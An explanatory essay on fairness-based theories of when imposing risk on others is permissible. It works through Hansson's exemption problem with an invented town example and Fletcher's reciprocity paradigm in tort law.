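# Fairness-Based Theories of When Imposing Risk on Others Is Permissible

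## Why imposing risk on others needs a justification

In moral philosophy, a risk imposition is an act or policy that raises the chance that someone else will be harmed. Examples include driving a car, heating a house with coal, running a chemical plant and going to work with a bad cold. Fairness-based theories, one family of accounts of when people may impose risks, hold that a person may expose others to a risk when it is part of a practice in which people expose one another on equitable terms and from which each exposed person gains. A practice here is a rule-governed social activity taken as a whole, such as driving.

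Philosophers began studying the ethics of imposing risk rather late. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) describes a conventional view that left risk to decision theory, the study of rational choice. Ethics would determine how good or bad each definite outcome is, and decision theory would use those values to determine what to do when the outcome is uncertain. This division of labour has no obvious place for the question of who imposes risk on whom.

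When a sober driver passes a pedestrian within the speed limit, the pedestrian's chance of dying is slightly higher for a few seconds than if the driver had stayed at home. If nothing happens, hardly anyone would say the driver wronged the pedestrian. Thomas Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* begins with a drunk driver, Beth, who swerves and narrowly misses Adam, who is on the sidewalk and never notices her. Adam is neither injured nor frightened, yet on a number of plausible accounts Beth has wronged him. Both drivers imposed a risk, though Beth's was much greater, and a theory of risk imposition has to account for our reactions to both.

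The probability of harm is a number between zero (impossible) and one (certain). Placani and Broadhead, in *Risk, Responsibility, and Their Relations*, describe two main ways to interpret that number. It can be someone's degree of belief, or it can be a frequency in some class of similar cases. A frequency depends on which class is used, so Adam's chance of dying differs depending on whether he is counted among all pedestrians whom cars pass or only those whom drunk drivers pass. Klaus Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, proposes that moral judgments about risk should rest on what a reasonable person would have to assume beforehand. A man who aims a pistol at his companion and pulls the trigger without knowing whether it is loaded has acted wrongly, even if the magazine turns out to be empty.

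Imposing a risk also differs from taking one. A climber alone on a rock face takes a risk, while the driver imposes one. The probability of death may be the same in both cases, but as the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, it matters morally whether a person stakes his own life or somebody else's to earn a fortune. The distinction is somewhat blurred because the pedestrian also contributes to the danger by being there. Steigleder grants this but keeps the distinction, because the pedestrian is usually entitled to be where she is and the driver decides whether to drive.

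### A right that would forbid nearly everything

If people have a right that others not harm them, it seems natural to add a right that others not expose them to a risk of harm. Martin Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition*, argues for this second right with an example of Russian roulette. A puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at the sleeping B and pulls the trigger on an empty chamber. A bystander could have used force to stop A, the state could punish him, and no amount of fun for A would justify what he did. These are the usual marks of a rights infringement, and a right against harm cannot explain them, because B was not harmed.

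Without exceptions, though, the duties that match this right would rule out a very wide range of ordinary actions, because most actions carry a risk for somebody. In Smith's example, pressing down a toaster's lever carries some chance, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills the neighbour. Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of paralysis. A project description from Stockholm University traces it to two assumptions, that rights are absolute and that a right against a risk is just as strong as the right against the harm itself.

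Recognizing a right only against risks above a certain size would be an easy repair, but the threshold is hard to justify. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how slight the probability of a rights-violating harm could be and still violate a right. He thought any number would look arbitrary to people who believe that even the theft of a penny or a pin infringes the owner's rights. They set no minimum size for certain harms, so they have no obvious grounds for setting a minimum probability for uncertain ones. Hansson grants that the analogy is imperfect, since a small chance of a large harm is not the same as a small harm. But he thinks it holds in the respect that matters, because rights theories protect each person uncompromisingly against disadvantages that others inflict. That protection prevents them from drawing a principled line between harms or between probabilities,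 so any threshold would have to come from outside the theory.

Smith adds two cases in which a threshold gives the wrong answer wherever it is set. In one, A first picks his revolver at random from a hundred thousand, only one of which holds a bullet. With six chambers each, B's chance of dying is one in 600,000, and with enough revolvers it drops below the risk from the toaster. A bystander could still rightly stop him. The other case comes from the philosopher David McCarthy. A man can secretly dump a toxic chemical either in a pond he shares with one neighbour, who would then run a one-in-a-thousand risk, or in a river with a million people downstream, who would each run a one-in-a-million risk. Under a threshold between those two figures, using the pond is wrong and using the river is permissible. But if the million risks are independent, the chance that dumping in the river harms at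 least one person is about 63 per cent (Smith puts it at 64).

McCarthy's own solution is to keep the right against every risk, however small, but give up the idea that rights are absolute. For example, someone who will die without a drug may take it from another person's stockpile when there is no time to ask. He infringes the owner's right but acts permissibly because his reasons are strong enough. Making toast is likewise permissible on this view, even though it imposes a small risk on a neighbour. But the neighbour then has a right that a wish for toast can outweigh, and it is hard to see what such a right is worth. Critics call this problem the cheapening of rights.

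Smith instead measures risk by how much special explanation the harm would need if it happened. If the toaster killed the neighbour, the death would need explaining, for example by faulty wiring, a gas leak or a missing alarm. If the revolver killed B, the death would need no special explanation, however many revolvers A had to choose from. This measure separates playing Russian roulette from making toast, which neither probability thresholds nor McCarthy's view does well. It seems less helpful with driving. A fatal accident with a careful driver usually calls for a special explanation, so careful driving would probably count as low-risk and infringe no right. That may be the correct verdict, but the measure leaves out who drives, who walks and who benefits, and much of the dispute over imposed risks concerns those questions.

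### Adding up expected harm

Risk analysts multiply the probability of each bad outcome by its severity, add up the products, and accept the risk if the total benefits are larger. This method avoids the paralysis problem because it permits acts such as making toast, whose benefits easily outweigh the expected harm.

The usual argument for the method is that chance evens out over many cases. In Hansson's example, a region can expect 300 traffic deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With so many accidents, about a hundred more people a year will actually die if belts are optional. The argument is good for choices of this kind, but it gives the method less support in one-off decisions, where chance doesn't even out. It also doesn't address how the deaths are distributed among people in either case.

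The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates that last point with a choice between two options. One exposes a single person to a 0.9 probability of death, and the other exposes each of a hundred people to a 0.01 probability. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 under the first option and 1.0 (100 × 0.01) under the second. If all deaths count equally and add up, maximising expected utility (the probability-weighted average of how good the outcomes are) requires the first option. That choice reduces expected deaths by 0.1, but it gives one person a 90 per cent chance of dying when the alternative would have given everyone a 99 per cent chance of survival.

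This case is an imperfect test of intuitions about fairness. If the hundred risks are independent, the chance that anyone dies is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) under the second option and 90 per cent under the first. A person might therefore choose the second because it is likelier to kill nobody, without caring about fairness. Hansson's version removes that complication. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The factory can send in the one competent repairman, who would face a 0.9 risk of dying in an explosion, or it can vent the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a 0.001 risk of death each. Expected deaths are 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if the gas is vented, and if the neighbours' risks are independent, venting is practically certain to kill someone.

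Hansson concedes that sending the repairman in is a fairly safe way to keep the number of deaths down. He claims only that a decision-maker who refuses, so as not to treat one individual unfairly, need not be irrational. Many people will think that avoiding this unfairness doesn't justify nine extra deaths. They can still accept his point, because they are weighing the unfairness against the deaths, whereas an expected utility calculation leaves the unfairness out.

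The standard calculation adds up gains and losses without regard to whose they are, so a large enough advantage to some people always justifies a disadvantage to another. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* concludes that this method makes no moral distinction between taking a risk for one's own benefit and imposing the same risk on someone else for that purpose. In Hansson's example, a polluting plant brings economic benefits to the Swedish population that exceed its total health risks. The calculation ignores the fact that the people living next to the plant bear all the health risks and receive a much smaller share of the economic benefits.

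Utilitarians could judge an act by its actual outcome rather than its expected utility. Sending a heavy transport over an unreinforced bridge with a 50 per cent chance of collapse would then have been right if the bridge happened to hold, but nobody could have known this when deciding whether to send it.

### Consent, actual and hypothetical

Contract theories, which ground moral rules in agreement, seem more promising, since agreement respects each person separately. One possible rule is that a risk is acceptable if everyone exposed to it consents. This works well enough between a surgeon and a patient, but in a town it would give each resident a veto over every other resident's car and over every coal stove whose smoke drifts across the street. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates." Refusing consent can also impose risks, since a neighbour who vetoes a coal stove may leave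 someone in the cold.

So contract theorists turn to hypothetical consent, the agreement that people would reach in an imagined initial situation where nobody knows their future position in society. The two best-known versions reach different conclusions. John Rawls assumed that the parties know nothing about their chances of occupying any particular position, and concluded that they would choose the society whose worst position is as good as possible (the maximin rule). John Harsanyi assumed that the chance of occupying a position matches its share of the population, so if a fifth of a society's members are migrant workers, each party has a 20 per cent chance of becoming one. He concluded that the parties would choose the society with the highest expected utility.

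Applying Harsanyi's and Rawls's initial situations to the earlier choice adds little. In Harsanyi's, each of the 101 people concerned has a 0.9/101 chance of dying under the first option (about 0.89 per cent) and a 1/101 chance under the second (about 0.99 per cent), so they choose the first, which is the same result that expected utility gave before. Rawls's parties ignore the probabilities, and since death is the worst outcome for anyone under either option, maximin gives them no reason to prefer one to the other. Maximin would favour the second if a 0.9 prospect of death itself counted as a position, but that depends on whether one judges people's situations by their prospects or by how things turn out, and the initial situation does not settle this.

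Hansson similarly objects that no single rule for choosing under uncertainty is accepted by all reasonable parties. If they agree only because they all apply the same rule, the rule explains their agreement and the contract adds nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the contract assumes the wrong kind of ignorance. Someone who lives beside a refinery knows who she is and where she lives, but not whether the refinery will make her ill. Pretending not to know her place in society gives her no new way to judge that.

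### The exemption problem

Hansson starts from the claim that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk through the actions of others, meaning a right that holds unless a strong enough reason overrides it. His central problem, the exemption problem, is to determine when that right is overridden, so that one person may expose another to risk. He adds that an overridden right is not cancelled, so there may still be obligations to the exposed person afterwards.

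Steigleder tries to solve the problem within a theory of rights, without appealing to reciprocity. He argues that agents have rights too, and that a general ban on some risks would restrict their freedom out of proportion to the protection it gave. He calls such risks F-risks, or risks to freedom, and holds that people may generally impose them. Some are F-risks because the harm is unlikely and also mild, or fully compensable, like the risk of spilling coffee on a borrowed book that one can replace. Others could kill, but the agent can control them well enough to be confident that they will not. Steigleder includes the risk that a careful driver poses to a pedestrian in this second group. He classes all other risks as W-risks, or risks to well-being, which are forbidden unless the exposed people agree to them, more fundamental rights of others take priority, or the risk is unavoidable in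 preventing greater ones. Risks of catastrophe are always W-risks, even when they seem controllable.

He offers this as an improvement on the fairness-based treatment of driving, which faces two serious objections. Pedestrians and cyclists who never drive do not impose the driver's risk in return, and if we count all the different risks people impose on each other, it is hard to tell whether they balance out. His alternative relies heavily on control, however, and he acknowledges that accidents injure and kill numerous pedestrians every year, some of them through the driver's fault. Nor can any single driver control the combined exhaust of all the cars, which he classes as a W-risk. For practices that impose W-risks permanently, such as a market economy or an industrial technology, he requires that every affected person's rights be better protected with the practice than without it, that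 inequalities in exposure stay within limits, and that society insure those who end up harmed. With these conditions, his rights-based theory includes much of what a fairness-based theory would require.

Hansson's solution requires the exposure to be part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Other fairness-based theories differ from his mainly in which conditions they stress. Four conditions recur. The first is reciprocity, which means that people who impose a risk should bear comparable risks from those they endanger. Second, the practice should leave every exposed person, not only the population as a whole, better off than under some stated alternative. Third, risks, permissions and benefits should be shared fairly, so that one class does not get nearly all the gain while another bears nearly all the danger. Fourth, those exposed should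 have a say in the risks they bear, and the most demanding form of this condition is informed consent.

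## Hansson's condition for acceptable risk

Hansson starts with a simple rule and amends it each time he finds a case it gets wrong. He presents the fifth version as a preliminary proposal that still needs specifying. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk states the same condition in slightly different words and cites his book *The Ethics of Risk* (2013) for it.

We can test all five versions on one imaginary town. Karin and Olof drive. Their neighbour Maja has never driven and gets around by bicycle. A chemical plant next to all three makes a paint solvent that none of them uses, and its owner, Nils, lives in another part of the country. Other plants, far from the town, make medicines that all four use. The table shows what each person gains and loses, with risks counted as expected losses. Each car imposes an expected loss of 1 on the other driver and 2 on Maja, who is less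 protected on her bicycle.

| | Own car | Other people's cars | Solvent plant | Medicines from distant plants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karin | +10 | −1 | −3 | +8 | +14 |
| Olof | +10 | −1 | −3 | +8 | +14 |
| Maja | 0 | −4 | −3 | +8 | +1 |
| Nils | 0 | 0 | +50 | +8 | +58 |

The numbers are invented to make it easy to see where the rules give different results. Hansson uses none, and he considers it somewhat problematic to add up even one person's gains and losses.

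### Five versions of the rule

Under the first version, a risk is acceptable if a benefit outweighs it, no matter who gets the benefit. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* calls this the collectivist principle. Karin gains 10 from driving and her neighbours lose 3, so she may drive, and so may Olof. Nils gains 50 from the plant and the three neighbours lose 9, so he may run it. He could even let his emissions grow until the neighbours lost 49. Hansson rejects the rule because it ignores each person's right not to be exploited by others who expose her to risks.

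The second version, at the other extreme, makes a risk acceptable only if the exposed person herself gets a benefit that outweighs it. *Risk Ethics* calls this the individualist principle. Under this principle, the plant has to close. Karin also has to stop driving, because her car imposes a disadvantage of 1 on Olof and brings him no benefit, and Olof has to stop for the same reason. Hansson points out that he gains nothing from strangers being allowed to drive in Stockholm, and they gain nothing from his driving. The rule could therefore stop all car traffic and almost all technology.

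This rule applies to one exposure at a time. If we consider only Karin's car, Olof loses 1. But the permission that lets Karin drive also lets Olof drive, and when both may drive, he is 9 ahead. To account for this, Hansson's third version uses the idea of reciprocally beneficial rights from social contract theory. If others may drive and endanger me, I may drive and endanger them to a corresponding degree. Hansson now also accepts a risk if it belongs to a system in which several people face the same risk and the exposed person's benefits from the system outweigh it.

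Under the third version, Karin and Olof may expose each other to risk. The permission to drive is worth nothing to Maja, and exposure to the cars makes her worse off by 4. The third version therefore forbids exposing her to them unless they bring her something worth more than 4, such as deliveries or visits from a doctor. Hansson writes that "we may suppose" the general permission to drive benefits everyone, but somebody would have to check whether it benefits people like Maja. The plant is still forbidden because its neighbours get nothing from the solvent.

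In Hansson's phrase, this version lets people exchange "apples for apples, but not apples for pears." He thinks that is too limiting. For example, a factory in your neighbourhood makes product A, which you don't use, and its emissions pose a very small risk to your health. A factory far away makes product B, which you do use, and one of its neighbours uses A but not B. You and that neighbour are in effect exchanging risks and benefits, though neither of you endangers the other. Real exchanges can involve much longer chains. The fourth version therefore drops the requirement that the risks be the same. Under it, a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

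The solvent plant can now be permitted. Its neighbours bear a risk so that people elsewhere can have solvent, and people elsewhere bear risks so that the town can have medicines. Karin and Olof each come out at +14 and Maja at +1, which is enough for the fourth version to permit both the plant and the cars that drive past her.

Hansson objects to the fourth version with a case much like Maja's. A society divides its labour force into a higher class, whose members lead protected lives, and a lower class, whose members face large occupational risks. The lower class is only marginally better off than it would be outside society, but that is enough for the fourth version to allow the arrangement. The fifth version adds that the exposed person has a right to a fair share of the system's advantages. Her exposure must be "part of an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage."

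On this version, Maja's +1 may no longer be enough when Nils has +58. If her share is unfair, the cars and the plant are acceptable only if the system gives her more. For example, the town could tax the solvent and use the money to build cycle paths, or Nils could fit filters. The condition doesn't say how much more she should get, and it doesn't obviously require that everyone benefit equally.

### What the clauses exclude

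The words "to her advantage" prevent one person's gain from justifying another's loss. Raising Nils's profit from 50 to 5,000 would not make it more acceptable to expose Maja unless some of the money reached her. Hansson adds that his condition changes what an analyst has to show before imposing a risk on a certain Ms. Smith. Ordinary risk analysis requires showing that the risk is acceptable as such, while his condition requires showing that it is acceptable for Ms. Smith to be exposed to it. He sees a similar difference in the debate over nuclear energy, where supporters stress how small the risks are and opponents question the act of risking an unlikely but calamitous accident.

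The word "equitable" excludes bargains that benefit the exposed person but exploit her. A worker in the lower class might well accept her dangerous job if the alternative were life outside society. Her acceptance would show that the job is better than that alternative, but the higher class could still be taking almost all the gains.

Because Hansson's condition refers to a "system", it judges risks by the practice they belong to rather than act by act. Karin's trip to buy ice cream doesn't have to benefit Olof, but it must be part of a practice that does. Presumably this covers only trips that follow the practice's rules, so a drunk driver could not appeal to the benefits of driving in general. For Hansson, whether an individual may impose a risk depends on the society's system, whereas Steigleder thinks that questions about how a whole society distributes its risks probably can't be answered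 until we know which risks an individual may impose. Hansson's approach explains more easily why Karin may drive for trivial reasons, but it also makes the permissibility of her trip depend on facts about the system that she can't control and may not know.

### Disease and disability

Suppose Maja doesn't drive because she has poor eyesight. The law gives her and Karin the same permission to drive, but it is worth 10 to Karin and nothing to Maja. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that an equitable system can be required to have mechanisms that eliminate, or compensate for, social inequalities caused by disease and disability. A good bus service would remove part of Maja's disadvantage, and a taxi allowance would compensate her for some of the rest. Disease can also make the same exposure more harmful. If Olof has asthma, exhaust that does 1 unit of harm to Karin might do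 3 to him, and he would have a claim to cleaner air or to some benefit in return.

This addition partly answers the complaint that reciprocity suits only people who can reciprocate. Equal permissions are no longer enough if illness makes them worthless to some people. But the entry does not explain why the addition singles out disease and disability. If Maja had good eyesight but couldn't afford a car, the permission would be just as useless to her. Her claim would then have to rest on the general requirement of a fair share.

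### What the exposed person is still owed

A system that meets the condition overrides the right of the people it exposes but does not cancel it, so obligations to them can remain. Hansson and Peterson (2001), in *Rights, risks, and residual obligations*, argue that these obligations can partly resolve the conflict between a person's right not to be exposed to involuntary risks and industries' right to carry out risky activities. In the town, Nils might be allowed to run the plant but still have to tell his neighbours what it emits, look for safer methods, and help those who fall ill.

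Nils may be unable to identify the people he has harmed. Hansson describes three chemicals, each of which reaches a thousand people and makes about five of them ill. The first causes a liver cancer that is otherwise very rare, so doctors can identify the victims. The second raises the rate of leukaemia from 1.0 to 1.5 per cent. About fifteen people fall ill, and nobody can tell which five cases the chemical caused. The third raises the rate of lung cancer from 10.0 to 10.5 per cent, an increase too small to distinguish from random variation. Nils could compensate the victims of the first chemical individually. With the second, he could pay all fifteen patients or everyone exposed. With the third, he might honestly believe that he had harmed nobody.

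The third chemical also makes it harder to show that a system works to someone's advantage. Hansson's rule of thumb is that epidemiological studies reliably detect an increase in a disease only if it is about 10 per cent or more. The lifetime risk of dying from one of the more common fatal diseases is around 10 per cent, so a chemical could add a one-in-a-hundred risk of death without any study detecting it. That is far above the levels most often proposed for when a lethal risk should concern us, which are one in 100,000 and one in a million.

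Nils therefore gets weak support from the fact that nobody has found extra illness near his plant. In science, the burden of proof is on whoever claims that an effect exists. Hansson argues that decisions about risk need a different standard, because it would be hard to defend ignoring every early sign of danger that fell short of full proof. His condition supports this, since it requires sufficient reasons to expose Maja, and ignorance about what the plant does to her is not a sufficient reason.

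### Mutual recklessness

Suppose that everyone in another town drives very fast. They share the danger equally, and the benefits of driving outweigh the risk for each of them, so the system seems equitable and to everyone's advantage. Yet it looks reckless. If the system meets the condition, the condition appears to be missing a requirement that people take reasonable care.

Whether this objection succeeds depends on what slower driving would be like. Suppose careful driving gives each resident a benefit of 10 and a burden of 1, for a balance of +9. Fast driving might give a benefit of 11 and a burden of 4, for a balance of +7. That is better than having no cars, but every resident would be better off if everyone slowed down. A defender of Hansson can say that fast driving does not work to the residents' advantage, because the relevant alternative is careful driving. This reply depends on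 the choice of baseline, which Hansson's wording leaves open apart from his remark about living outside society.

Suppose the residents love speed, so that fast driving gives each of them a benefit of 15 and a burden of 4, for a net gain of 11, and everyone prefers it to careful driving. I think a defender should accept that fast driving is permissible in this case. The residents resemble racing drivers on a closed track, who endanger one another for something they all want, and it is hard to say which of them has a complaint. In a real town, fast driving would also endanger children, visitors and people who dislike speed. Most of them would be better off with slower traffic, so the condition would count against fast driving there.

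Some readers will still think that the speed-lovers act wrongly. Whether the condition allows for this depends on its wording. In 2004, Hansson wrote that nobody should be exposed to a risk *unless* the exposure meets the condition. This makes the condition necessary and leaves room for a further principle that forbids even fair exchanges of risk when they are careless with life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that exposure can be regarded as acceptable *if* it meets the condition, which makes the condition sound sufficient. But the entry presents reciprocal exchange as only part of the solution to the exemption problem. It also says that intentions matter, as in the moral difference between throwing a brick at someone from a high building and throwing one down without checking whether anyone is below. The condition is easier to defend if it is only necessary, but then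 it doesn't fully tell us when people may impose risks.

### Where one practice ends and another begins

Whether Maja's exposure to the cars is acceptable seems to depend on where we draw the boundary of the system. If the system includes only driving, she is at −4 and the exposure is unacceptable. Adding the solvent plant puts her at −7. Adding the distant plants that make her medicines as well puts her at +1, and the exposure at least works to her advantage. The cars are equally dangerous to her in all three cases. A company seeking permission for an activity will describe it as a small part of a beneficial industrial economy, while its opponents will describe it as a separate activity.

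Hansson notices a similar problem in ordinary risk analysis. People can bundle decisions in many ways, and how they do it can strongly influence what they decide. For example, an authority may give protecting workers against radiation a different priority depending on whether it groups this with other radiation issues or with other workplace issues. Hansson makes this point about maximising expected utility and doesn't apply it to his own condition, but it applies there too.

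One response, requiring every separable activity to benefit everyone it exposes to risk, would undo the step from the third version to the fourth. The solvent plants and the medicine plants are separable, so Maja could demand that the solvent plants close while the medicine plants stay open. The neighbours of the medicine plants, who use solvent and perhaps no medicines, could demand the reverse. If both kinds of plant closed, the two groups would have nothing left to exchange.

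It seems better to treat all of a society's risk-taking as one system. This fits Hansson's phrase "social system" and his two factories, whose only connection is that people who live near one buy from the other. It also prevents anyone from manipulating the result by choosing where to draw a system's boundary. However, a company could still include a needless risk in a system that benefits people overall. Suppose that filters on all chemical plants would cut the burden on each neighbour from 3 to 1 and, through higher prices, reduce the value of the medicines from 8 to 7. Maja would go from +1 to +2, and Karin and Olof from +14 to +15. The unfiltered emissions make all three worse off, but the system would still pass because it benefits each of them overall. The total should therefore be combined with a second test of whether society could remove a risk without making anyone much worse off.

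Private cars would pass this second test, because Karin and Olof would each lose 9 without them. Some other part of the system would then have to make up for the cars' effect on Maja. I think this answer is workable, but we could no longer say that driving is acceptable, only that a system with this much driving in it is. Even to know that, we would need to know roughly how everyone fares under all of a society's risks and benefits.

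### Unjust background conditions

Suppose that Nils starts paying each neighbour of the plant a yearly sum worth 6. The plant now leaves each of them 3 better off, and they get what looks like a reasonable share of its profits. But suppose also that Maja lives beside the plant because landlords elsewhere refuse to rent to people of her ethnic group. She gains from the plant as her neighbours do, but she is exposed to its risk only because of an injustice.

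If "equitable" refers only to how the plant's gains are divided, the condition permits her exposure. If it refers to the whole society, the condition forbids her exposure, but it also seems to forbid all other impositions of risk, because every actual society is unjust in some respect. Read strictly, it would forbid Karin to drive to work, and so lead to the same paralysis it was meant to avoid.

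A defender can answer by asking whether a particular exposure depends on the injustice. If landlords rented to everyone, Karin would still drive to work and expose Olof to much the same risk, but Maja would probably not live beside the plant. So Maja's exposure depends on the discrimination in a way that Olof's does not. This reading fits Hansson's original complaint that the collectivist principle fails to protect people from being exploited by those who expose them to risks. Nils benefits from Maja's lack of alternatives even if he did nothing to create it.

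It also helps that Hansson calls his proposal a criterion for the *social* acceptance of risks. A society that fails the criterion has to change its housing market or its factories, but every resident doesn't necessarily have to stop driving until it does. Still, people in that society need to know which risks they may impose on others. Hansson's wording implies that while the system is not equitable, other people's right not to be exposed to those risks remains in force. To avoid this conclusion, he would need to add an account of what individuals may do in the meantime.

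### Whether "equitable" assumes the answer

Hansson's condition is informative even though it makes the fairness of imposing a risk depend on the fairness of a system, because its other clauses have content of their own. The requirement of advantage rules out any system that leaves Maja with a net loss, whatever one thinks fairness is. The shift from acts to systems explains why Karin may drive even though a particular trip does nothing for Olof. The word "equitable" is needed only to judge how people divide the gains from a system that already benefits each of them.

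For that purpose, however, the condition needs a theory of distributive justice, and different theories lead to different verdicts. An egalitarian will think Maja's +1 is far too little compared with Nils's +58. Someone who believes that owners are entitled to whatever buyers freely pay them may see nothing wrong with that gap. A third person might accept the size of the gap but insist that those who bear the most risk should get the largest share of the gains, in which case Karin and Olof also have a complaint. Hansson rules out the two-class labour force and, in the encyclopedia entry, uncompensated disadvantages from disease and disability. He leaves undecided a wide range of distributions between those cases and full equality.

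This is less damaging than full circularity, because how to divide known gains is easier to answer than the general question of when risks are permissible, and political philosophers have developed many detailed answers to it. Two people who disagree about Nils's profits can still agree that his neighbours must gain something. But when people disagree about a risk because they disagree about who deserves what, Hansson's condition won't settle the dispute.

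## Reciprocal and nonreciprocal risks in tort law

To apply Hansson's condition, we need to know how a society's risks and benefits fall on everyone in it. In 1972 the American legal scholar George Fletcher proposed a much smaller comparison, between the risks that two people impose on each other. He meant it for tort cases, where a court usually has only two parties before it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law* (2003) places tort among the main branches of private law, alongside contract, property and restitution. In a typical tort case, someone who has suffered an injury or lost property (the plaintiff) asks a court to make another person (the defendant) pay for the loss. If the court refuses, the plaintiff bears the loss herself, so the court is deciding which of the two will bear it. Criminal law deals with punishment, and ordering someone to stop an activity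 requires a separate remedy, the injunction.

Courts hold people liable for accidents mainly under negligence, which requires a failure to take reasonable care, or strict liability, which does not. Strict liability covers varied activities, including blasting, crop dusting, keeping wild animals, and flying when a plane crashes into a house. Fletcher asked what these activities have in common.

### Reasonableness and reciprocity

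Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, argued that accident law contains two rival "paradigms". Under the paradigm of reasonableness, a court asks whether the risk was worth running for society as a whole. If its benefits exceed its costs, the victim gets nothing. The best-known version is Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, which makes it negligent to omit a precaution when B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss it would cause. If a guard rail would prevent a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $50,000 injury, the expected loss is $500, so leaving out a $300 rail is negligent. Leaving out a $700 rail is reasonable, and a passenger it would have saved bears the whole $50,000 loss. Weston (1994), in *The Metaphysics of Modern Tort Theory*, notes that the efficiency test economists generally apply to tort law similarly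 requires that those who gain be able to compensate those who lose, but doesn't require them to do so.

Under Fletcher's paradigm of reciprocity, a court considers only the two parties, not the activity's value to society. It compares the risk that caused the injury with the risks the victim was imposing on the defendant. If the risk that caused the injury was "greater in degree and different in order," it is nonreciprocal, and the victim is entitled to compensation. When the parties expose each other to roughly the same degree of risk, the risks are reciprocal, and whoever gets hurt bears the loss.

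The principle refers to both the degree of a risk, meaning how much risk there is, and its "order", and it is not entirely clear how the two fit together. Fletcher sometimes uses "order" to mean the kind of risk. But he also counts the risk from a driver who runs red lights as nonreciprocal, though that driver only creates more of the same kind of danger that every driver creates. If a risk always had to differ in kind as well as degree, that driver would owe nothing. So either "order" means something like order of magnitude, or a difference in kind is only a sign that two risks don't offset each other. On both readings, whether a risk is nonreciprocal depends mainly on its degree.

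Fletcher based the principle on a claim about equality, which he modelled on John Rawls's first principle of justice. Everyone has a right to "the maximum amount of security compatible with a like security for everyone else." People who endanger one another equally are equally secure, and each can be expected to put up with the resulting accidents. Someone who faces more danger than she creates has less than her share of security, and if the extra danger injures her, she is entitled to compensation.

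### Reservoirs, ships, planes and pets

In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), two mill owners had built a reservoir over disused mine shafts filled with soil and rubbish. The weight of the water broke through the shafts and flooded the plaintiff's nearby coal mine. The engineer and the contractor had been careless, but they were independent contractors, so the owners were not liable for their negligence. The House of Lords still held the owners liable for the damage. In the court below, Mr Justice Blackburn had reasoned that a person who collects something on his land that is likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it in "at his peril." Lord Cairns agreed, and emphasized that the reservoir was a "non-natural" use of the land.

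Fletcher thinks neither judge gave an adequate reason for strict liability. Water in a pipe and fire in a fireplace also do mischief if they escape, and Blackburn would hardly have wanted strict liability for those. Cairns came closer. The reservoir exposed the miners to a danger that was not part of their way of life, and they exposed the mill to nothing similar. Fletcher then imagines the reservoir in textile country, full of mills, dams and reservoirs, where the owners all expose one another to a risk of flooding. He would not apply strict liability there, because it would only replace each owner's risk of being flooded with a risk of having to pay for someone else's flood damage.

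Oxford University Press's teaching material on the tort gives a later definition of non-natural use as a special use that brings increased danger to others. This is close to Fletcher's reading, but the definition also excludes uses that are proper for the general benefit, an exception that belongs to the paradigm of reasonableness.

Two older cases that the House of Lords relied on fit Fletcher's principle less well. In *Smith v. Kenrick*, the owner of a higher mine dug out all his coal and left no barrier, so water seeped down and obstructed work in the lower mine, but the lower owner recovered nothing. In *Baird v. Williamson*, the higher owner pumped up extra water that ran into the mine below, and he had to pay although he had not been negligent. In both cases, water from the higher mine could flood the lower one, but not the reverse. The judges distinguished the cases by whether the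 water had flowed naturally or through the defendant's act. A court therefore needs some other way to decide which risks each person has created before it can compare them.

Fletcher's other leading case is *R. C. Vincent and Another v. Lake Erie Transportation Company*. The steamship Reynolds had finished unloading at the plaintiffs' dock in Duluth when a storm made it impossible to leave safely. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore through, while the waves threw it against the dock and did $500 of damage. The Supreme Court of Minnesota (1910) rejected the shipowner's argument that good seamanship freed it from liability. The crew had acted prudently, but they had saved the ship by letting it damage the dock, so the owner had to pay. The judges compared the case to that of a starving man who may take food without guilt but should pay for it when he can.

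The deciding fact for Fletcher is that the ship endangered the dock in a way that the dock did not endanger the ship. If two sailors had instead tied their ships to a single buoy, each ship would have threatened to scrape the other, and neither owner would have a claim. Fletcher admits that the dock case isn't ideal, because shipowners and dock owners deal with each other commercially and could settle such matters by contract, so he asks readers to imagine a shipowner who never bargains with dock owners.

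Planes impose a nonreciprocal risk on people in the houses below, who create no danger to them, while two planes flying in the same area endanger each other equally. The American Law Institute is an organization of lawyers that publishes influential summaries of the law. When Fletcher wrote, its latest draft restatement of tort law made pilots and aircraft owners strictly liable for ground damage but not for mid-air collisions. If a well-maintained plane broke up, struck another plane and then landed on a barn, the barn's owner could recover damages without proving that anyone was careless, but the other plane's owner could not. The institute reached this position with some hesitation, having proposed a year earlier that strict liability apply only to abnormal aviation risks.

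Similarly, the keeper of a coyote or a circus elephant pays for the damage it does even if he was careful, but owners of ordinary pets are not strictly liable. Most households have pets, children or visiting friends who create small risks for the neighbours, and Fletcher thinks these risks offset one another "as a class," whether or not a particular plaintiff has any pets, children or visitors. An unruly horse in a city exceeds this shared level of risk, so he would hold its owner strictly liable too.

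### Negligence as excess risk

Fletcher argues that this principle explains negligence, which depends on fault, as well as strict liability, and that the two differ only in which background risks a court compares with the defendant's. In strict liability cases, these are the everyday risks that people in the community impose on one another. In most negligence cases, they are the risks that are normal in a particular activity. Skiers who ski in the usual way endanger one another about equally and owe one another nothing for ordinary collisions. A skier who goes down a crowded slope with his eyes shut creates an additional risk and owes compensation if it injures someone.

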